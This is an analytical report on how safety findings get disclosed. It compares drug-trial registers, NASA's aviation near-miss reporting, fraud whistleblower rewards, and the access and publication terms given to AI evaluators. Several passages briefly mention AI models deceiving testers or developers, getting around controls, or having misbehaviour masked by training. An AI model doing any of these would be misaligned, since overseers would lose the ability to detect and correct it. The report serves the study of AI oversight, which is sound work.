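Registering a trial makes its existence public but doesn't ensure that the sponsor reports the results. American law generally requires results to be reported within a year after researchers finish collecting data on the primary outcome. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under this rule had no results in the register. It had sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 sponsors and researchers (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026).

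Marty Makary, then the head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Lawyers who advise such companies disagree. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* accepts that a few sponsors may be hiding something but blames most missing results on process failures. The 29.6% figure doesn't show whether the missing results were worse than the reported ones, so it can't settle the dispute. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* says the FDA did not say which years it examined.

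The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, so trial results one year overdue could cost the sponsor $3.65 million. But RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* found no sign on the agency's website that it had fined anybody in the last five years. A sponsor with an embarrassing result has little reason to fear a fine the FDA doesn't impose. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator often acted on the worst readings. Still, the FDA could send its reminders only because the register showed which results were missing.

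### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington while approaching the airport. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake about six weeks earlier and told their company, but no system existed to warn other airlines. Flying's *ASRS* describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975.

A pilot who reports a near miss often has to admit breaking a rule, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both writes the rules and punishes people who break them. The FAA started a programme for reporting safety problems, but in 1976 it gave the job of handling reports to NASA, which can't suspend a pilot's licence. The FAA still pays for the programme. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone can send NASA a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

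NASA removes the names of people and companies before it shares what it has learned. According to Boldmethod, NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, as proof of the report, and destroys the original. The FAA has promised not to use the reports in disciplinary cases (NASA, 2021).

People who report a violation also get some protection if the FAA learns of it in another way. According to Flying, they can avoid a penalty for a minor violation if they report it within 10 days. A pilot who drifts off an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it quickly. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

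Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System grew from about 400 a month in the early years to roughly 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. This is good evidence that people will use a channel that protects them, but it doesn't show whether flying became safer or more dangerous, because there were also more flights, more people knew about the immunity, and airlines set up reporting programmes of their own. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid sample.

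Suppose an airline has 1,000 dangerous incidents in a year and its crews report 10% of them. A few years later it has 600 incidents a year and crews report half. Reports have tripled, from 100 to 300, although incidents have fallen by 40%. An AI company that received more internal reports after promising not to punish people for reporting could look worse for the same reason. If managers judged safety teams by the number of reports, they would bring back the pressure to keep quiet.

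The aviation reporting system also had no control group, because it covered the whole country at once. Its lasting use is a reason to take it seriously, but nobody can say how many crashes it prevented.

The system's main achievement was to reduce the fear of blame, which was possible because the FAA had penalties to waive. An AI engineer has fewer rules to break and is more likely to fear a manager than a regulator. A government agency's promise to waive penalties would therefore reassure an engineer less than it reassures a pilot, unless the agency also kept the report from the employer. Hiding the employer's name would also be difficult. NASA can describe a confusing runway without naming an airline, but a report about a new model's behaviour might reveal which of a handful of companies made it. If NASA-style editing did conceal which chatbot gave dangerous advice, patients would not know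 which one to avoid.

### Paying people who report fraud

Immunity can save witnesses from punishment, but it doesn't replace a lost salary. The United States has long tried to make up for that loss by paying people who expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a Civil War law, a private person can sue a company for cheating the government and keep part of the money recovered. The share is 15% to 25% if the Department of Justice joins the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. *The Inside Track* (2024) reports that many countries now reward people for information about tax evasion and other financial crimes.

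In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied 5,138 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012. Decisions by three appeals courts had raised the likely payment in their regions, so the researchers could compare the affected courts with the rest.

After such a decision, people filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The Department of Justice investigated the average case 36.5% longer. The share of cases it joined rose by about 3%, as did the share that ended in a settlement. If bigger rewards had attracted baseless claims, as critics had feared, more of the lawsuits should have failed. The share of employees who first reported the problem inside the company did not fall, though critics had also feared that employees would go straight to the government.

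Dey and colleagues interpret the longer investigations and extra settlements as signs of better information. This is plausible, but two of the decisions also exposed companies to larger damages or penalties, which gave them more reason to settle even weak cases. The increase in lawsuits is therefore firmer evidence than the improvement in their quality.

The same study tracked up to 1,168 of the whistleblowers. In their lawsuits, more than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Their later incomes were about $6,500 a year lower than those of similar colleagues. The expected reward of about $140,000 would cover that loss for more than 21 years.

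Dey and colleagues estimated income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so they would have missed anyone who took a pay cut without moving. Fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so most people may have received nothing even though the average reward was $140,000. A cautious employee with a mortgage may care more about the risk of getting nothing than about the average. For an employee at an AI company who holds millions in shares, $140,000 would be too little to matter.

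### Whether money weakens the wish to do right

People who would have reported fraud out of conscience might start to treat reporting as a financial decision once a reward exists. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing* (2018) discusses this tension and notes that some programmes pay only above a threshold. The US tax authority, for instance, required at least $2 million to be in dispute. An employee who discovers a $500,000 fraud might infer that the government doesn't care about it. In an experiment published in 2017, Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg found that a reward programme with a threshold could discourage people from promptly reporting a fraud too small to qualify.

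The False Claims Act study doesn't rule out that rewards deter people who would otherwise report out of conscience. Every court in it already offered rewards, so the study compared larger payments with smaller ones. If offering any payment at all changes how people think about reporting, both groups of courts would have lost similar numbers of these witnesses, and the study would not have detected the loss.

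Rewards for reporting wrongdoing may also prevent it. Chicago Booth describes research by Lee that found that state laws like the False Claims Act reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and that a reward programme run by the stock market regulator had a similar effect. Executives have a reason not to commit fraud if they know a colleague could earn money by reporting it.

All these programmes work only when a company has broken a law and an authority can make it pay, because the reward comes out of the money recovered. Many AI failures break no law and produce no fine. The False Claims Act might apply if a company knowingly lied about a medical chatbot to sell it to a government hospital, but probably not if the chatbot harmed patients in a way nobody had promised to prevent.

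A reward can also delay public disclosure. False Claims Act cases begin in secret so that the government can investigate without alerting the company, and most stay secret for about two years. If the whistleblower discusses the case publicly before then, the court can dismiss it. If a case involved a dangerous chatbot at a government hospital, the government would learn of the danger quickly and could stop using the chatbot, but a private hospital with the same chatbot might hear nothing until the case became public.

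## Rules adopted and proposed for AI companies and evaluators

Rewards like those of the False Claims Act require legislation, but evaluators can decide for themselves whose money to take. METR has made the opposite decision from Apollo Research, which tests whether models might secretly work against their developers.

### Fees, donations and friendships

METR is funded mostly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies, though it does use free tokens from them, and it cannot accept donations from people who work at the companies building the most advanced models. METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate.

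Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks companies to pay the market price for its work. Apollo wants evaluation to grow into an industry like older, larger ones, and argues that evaluators should earn a fair wage at least until better mechanisms exist. It won't accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from companies whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in that company's evaluation.

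A fee is better than a gift in one way, because the evaluator earns it and has no reason to feel grateful. It also pays for the work, though it has to be high enough. Factory auditors in Gujarat often reported false pollution readings when their fees were too low to cover an honest audit. But Apollo's rules can't stop a company from paying in full for a damaging report and hiring another evaluator the next year. METR has no such income to lose, but donors may not pay for as much testing as a whole industry needs.

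METR refuses fees but still depends on developers for access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without any company's involvement, all tested Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba that anyone could download and run.

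Rules about money don't cover friendship either. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with "No". An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would generally be considered unfit to audit it, and Gyges thinks the same standard would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

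METR falls short of the standard set for accountants, but that does not show that a friendship has changed any of its findings. In a field this small, excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave nobody competent to do the work. A narrower rule could bar people from assessing a team that includes their partner, housemate or close friend.

Evaluators also train their staff to be discreet. As of February 2026, METR's confidentiality rules told staff not to comment on companies based on non-public information. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR praises people who handle secrets carefully and keeps a log of slips and near misses. Apollo gives every new project its highest level of secrecy and requires a reason to lower it.

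Companies would be unwise to share secrets with an evaluator that took no precautions against careless disclosure. But people who hear only about careless remarks may become cautious about things they are free to say. METR could also log cases where someone withheld a finding that no agreement required them to keep confidential.

### Terms for evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, Anthropic could stop METR from publishing a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

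Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the team to the resident examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. The company's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

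A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses their inner workings. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and those quoted from Apollo in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

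| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the company can have removed | Sensitive information in predefined categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
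| What the evaluator can say about removals | That they happened, and whether its findings depended on them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affect its conclusions |
| Another important limit | Anthropic decides what belongs in the categories | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

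METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published soon afterward, shows how much a company can remove without a veto. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR described Anthropic's right to redact more broadly than EconoTimes did, as covering any non-public information in the post.

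Anthropic removed nothing when it had a veto, but it removed most of the best evidence when it could only redact. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues saw only a report that Anthropic had prepared, whereas the October team saw internal data. An evaluator with more access learns more that a company wants to protect, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is.

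In the spring, METR often didn't mention that evidence had been removed. In November, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they can now see which conclusions depend on it and trust those conclusions less.

Transluce accepted a limit on publication that could hide an entire failure. If it finds that a model used only inside OpenAI deceives its testers, it can tell OpenAI and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it cannot publish that result. The insiders who spoke to Mills were worried about models that never left the company. Transluce has at least said that it will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

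Apollo's rule about staff conversations is awkward for an employee who knows of a failure. To ask OpenAI to attest to something an employee said, Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it was, which could identify the employee if only a few people knew it. But the rule does protect readers from rumours, and if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

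Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to the employee-like access Sam Altman endorsed in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the programme as valuable work by credible partners that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

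Goodfire's position is the most ambiguous of the four. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols provide for declarations of interests and cool-off periods. In other professions, cool-off periods usually make examiners wait before taking a job with a company they have examined. A possible sale of the whole firm creates a much larger conflict of interest than one examiner's future job.

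OpenAI's principles for safety assessors also include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers accept the same idea, but they set the publication date before anyone knows how hard the fix will be. If OpenAI can ask for a delay after reading a finding, the evaluator has to refuse people it works with every day to publish on time.

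### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Contracts with evaluators do little to protect an engineer who fears being fired. The table summarises two laws and one bill that would protect some witnesses from retaliation.

| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | Reports it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
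| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, applied to its AI Act | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors, suppliers' workers, trainees and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act |
| The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in May 2025 | Current and former employees, and contractors | Certain security lapses, violations of federal law, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public |

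SB 53 is the narrowest of these rules. It does not protect contractors or outside researchers. It also does not protect a salesperson or an engineer on another team who sees something alarming, though those employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a breach of the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A chatbot that gives patients dangerous advice about medicines, one at a time, would not qualify.

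The law requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and to give anyone who files a report an update at least once a month. Employers must also tell those employees about their rights. Employers don't have to publish their whistleblowing policies, so Anthropic and xAI, whose policies were still private in November 2025, could comply without releasing them.

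The European rules cover more witnesses. The AI Office, which supervises the makers of the most capable models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Unlike SB 53, the EU whistleblower directive also protects a witness who goes public if the company and the authorities have failed to act within a set time, usually three months, or if the danger is imminent.

Under the EU whistleblower directive, if a person proves that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. That rule would be useful in disputes like the one between OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed, where the company holds the evidence about its motives. It would apply only if the directive covered the report, and the directive might not cover conversations with an outside evaluator about an investigation.

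It is unclear how far the directive protects outside researchers. In Europe, an evaluator under contract probably counts as a contractor, and the directive lists early cancellation of a contract and blacklisting as forms of retaliation. The directive probably doesn't apply to a professor who tests a chatbot through an ordinary paid account, because the professor has no working relationship with the company. That professor, who stands to lose an account rather than a job, needs a safe harbour like those some bug bounties offer.

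None of these rules can force a company to offer a new grant. An evaluator that loses a contract halfway through might have a claim, but an evaluator the company never contacts again would find it very hard to prove the reason.

### Reports that companies must make

If the law requires a company to report a failure, no employee has to volunteer to do it. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.

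The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

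These duties reduce a company's discretion but don't remove it. In California, a model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts as a critical incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the increase in risk is material, and could overrule an engineer who wants to report the behaviour.

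European law requires an incident report only after somebody has been harmed, which excludes most failures that evaluators find. A laboratory that gets 30 dangerous answers from a chatbot, for example, doesn't meet that threshold, even though it has found something that could kill a patient. Pilots report near misses to NASA because many near misses precede each crash. A similar system for AI would have to accept reports of failures that haven't yet caused harm, from outsiders as well as companies, and send them to a body that doesn't punish the reporter.

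California has a partial reporting system. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, so a contractor or professor who lacks legal protection can still report one. The state keeps individual reports out of public records. It will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but users may not be able to tell from these which product to avoid.

A report of what happened may also explain little about why it happened. METR's recommendations for assessing the risk of losing control of AI include a method for analysing a developer's internal incidents and checking whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misbehaviour. OpenAI had excluded the role of training from the Hugging Face investigation. If investigators can't examine the role of training, a company could train a model to stop showing a problem without removing the cause, and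 later evaluators would have nothing to report.

The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 relies on auditors. According to Reuters, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so a company can choose its auditor before it knows what the auditor will have to check. The commitments are voluntary, and Koch objects that they leave the companies to police themselves.

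Gujarat's factories also hired their own outside auditors, who routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. AI auditors have more to lose if someone else repeats the test, but the deadline only ensures that there will be an auditor. Who pays the auditor, who can dismiss it and whether it can publish its findings would matter more.

### One finding under two agreements

Suppose an AI company gives a university laboratory a year of free access and computing, in two six-month periods. The laboratory asks the company's chatbot 1,000 questions about medicines and gets dangerous advice in 30 of the answers. The table shows what happens to this result under a friendly arrangement with no written rules, and then under an agreement designed to make disclosure routine. Day 0 is the day the laboratory finishes the test.

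| Day | Goodwill | Written agreement |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | The laboratory outlines its plans in an email | It registers the model version, the questions and the result that counts as a failure: dangerous advice in more than 1% of answers |
| 0 | It counts 30 dangerous answers | It counts 30 dangerous answers |
| 1 | It emails its contact at the company | It sends the result to the company and the register, which announces that a report is due on day 45 |
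| 14 | The contact asks whether the questions were realistic, and the laboratory starts more tests | The company's time to request redactions ends, and each request must cite a reason on the agreed list |
| 45 | The company says a better model is coming, and the laboratory agrees to wait | The laboratory publishes the result with the company's reply |
| 90 | It applies for the second half of its funding and mentions "preliminary safety results" | The second half arrives automatically |
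| 120 | The new model gives 10 dangerous answers | The laboratory repeats the test and publishes the improvement |
| 200 | It publishes a paper about the fall from 3% to 1% | |

In the middle column, if 1,000 patients a day ask the chatbot such questions, it gives them about 3,050 dangerous answers between day 45 and day 200, before any of them could have read about the problem. This happens even though nobody lies, the company never asks the laboratory to hide anything, and each delay has a reasonable explanation. Publishing on day 45 would not prevent all of those answers, but it would warn patients, doctors and pharmacists.

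The laboratory faces most of the pressure on days 14, 45 and 90, when it has to choose between publishing and pleasing someone. The written agreement settles those choices on day −60, before the laboratory has any bad news to deliver or the company knows whether the result will embarrass it.

The agreement has to guard against some evasions. The company could replace the model on day 10, so it must keep the tested version available until the laboratory publishes. It could also object to every paragraph, so somebody outside both organisations should settle disputes about redactions before day 45. Transluce can take its disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is quicker than going to court but still leaves the decision with the sponsor. The company could secure the funding by paying both halves to the university before the test begins.

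Each main term already exists somewhere.

| Term | Where it exists today |
|---|---|
| A test registered in advance | Drug trials |
| A publication date fixed in advance | Software flaws reported by Project Zero or CERT/CC |
| Redaction only for listed reasons | Anthropic's agreement with METR, though Anthropic decides what the list covers |
| The right to say that redactions affected the conclusions | METR's, Transluce's and Apollo's agreements |
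| Payment that the examined company cannot withhold | Gujarat's factory audits, through a central fund |

No experiment has tested these terms together on AI evaluations. Drug companies often fail to report the results of registered trials, so someone would need to check the register for evaluations with no report by day 45. The laboratory's staff could also follow every rule and still soften their wording because they like their contact at the company. Reporting the number of dangerous answers first, in a form agreed on day −60, would limit this.

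### Objections to binding terms

Companies worry about false alarms, since a headline about dangerous medical advice could hurt sales even if the result is a fluke. A larger test makes flukes less likely. Suppose the chatbot's true rate of dangerous advice is 0.5%, which the agreement counts as acceptable. It would exceed the 1% limit by chance in about 9% of 100-question tests, but in only about 1% of 1,000-question tests. The company also has 45 days to repeat the test, and the laboratory prints the company's reply.

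A bigger sample won't correct unrealistic questions or biased graders. The company should therefore object to questions before registration, when it can't yet know which will produce bad answers. If it discovers a real mistake later, the laboratory should publish the correction as well.

Secrecy is easier to justify when a report would help attackers. The list of permitted redactions should therefore cover instructions for getting a model to explain how to build a weapon, but not the fact that those instructions work. The company could not use this justification to withhold the medical finding.

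Trade secrets are harder to separate from the finding. After METR's October assessment, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted text. The company refused on 4 December in White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing information was highly sensitive commercially and could speed up other developers. It conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off it continues to assess.

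Anthropic's reason has some merit, because evidence about how AI speeds up research might show a rival how to do the same. That is a serious concern for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. Anthropic also said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, which included an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. The public therefore learned the finding but not most of the evidence for it.

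The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. A few readers with no product of their own to improve could check METR's reasoning without making the methods public. But they would also have to keep secrets, and the company might put the same pressure on them as on the evaluators.

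Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that confidential checking can't yet replace public evidence. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. An auditor can verify a claim privately if everybody agrees on how to measure it, as with the cash in a bank account. But AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to test whether a model would try to escape human control. If outsiders can't see the evidence, they can't work out better methods or notice that an evaluator has relied on a bad one. The argument applies less to the chatbot's medical advice, since pharmacists already know which combinations of drugs are dangerous.

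A company may refuse to sign strict terms that leave evaluators free to publish. Suppose ten laboratories would each find a different failure, and half of them would eventually publish under goodwill arrangements, so the public would learn of five failures. If strict terms led the company to admit only six laboratories, and all six published, the public would learn of six. If it admitted only four, the public would learn of at most four, even though every evaluator was free to publish.

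Evaluators therefore have a reason to accept imperfect terms, as METR, Apollo and Transluce have done, and to tell readers what those terms are. They could also agree on minimum terms, so that a company can't pass over a demanding evaluator for one that accepts less. Transluce's final report will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. A shared minimum is most useful if companies need a credible evaluator, and the accord's deadline for hiring auditors makes that more likely.

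Laws could discourage companies from refusing access to outside evaluators. SB 53 requires the largest developers to state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, although it doesn't require them to use any. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December ways for governments to fund evaluators who work inside companies, secure their access and keep them independent. If a government guaranteed access for evaluators who met a public standard, a company could no longer respond to a damaging report by ending the evaluator's access.
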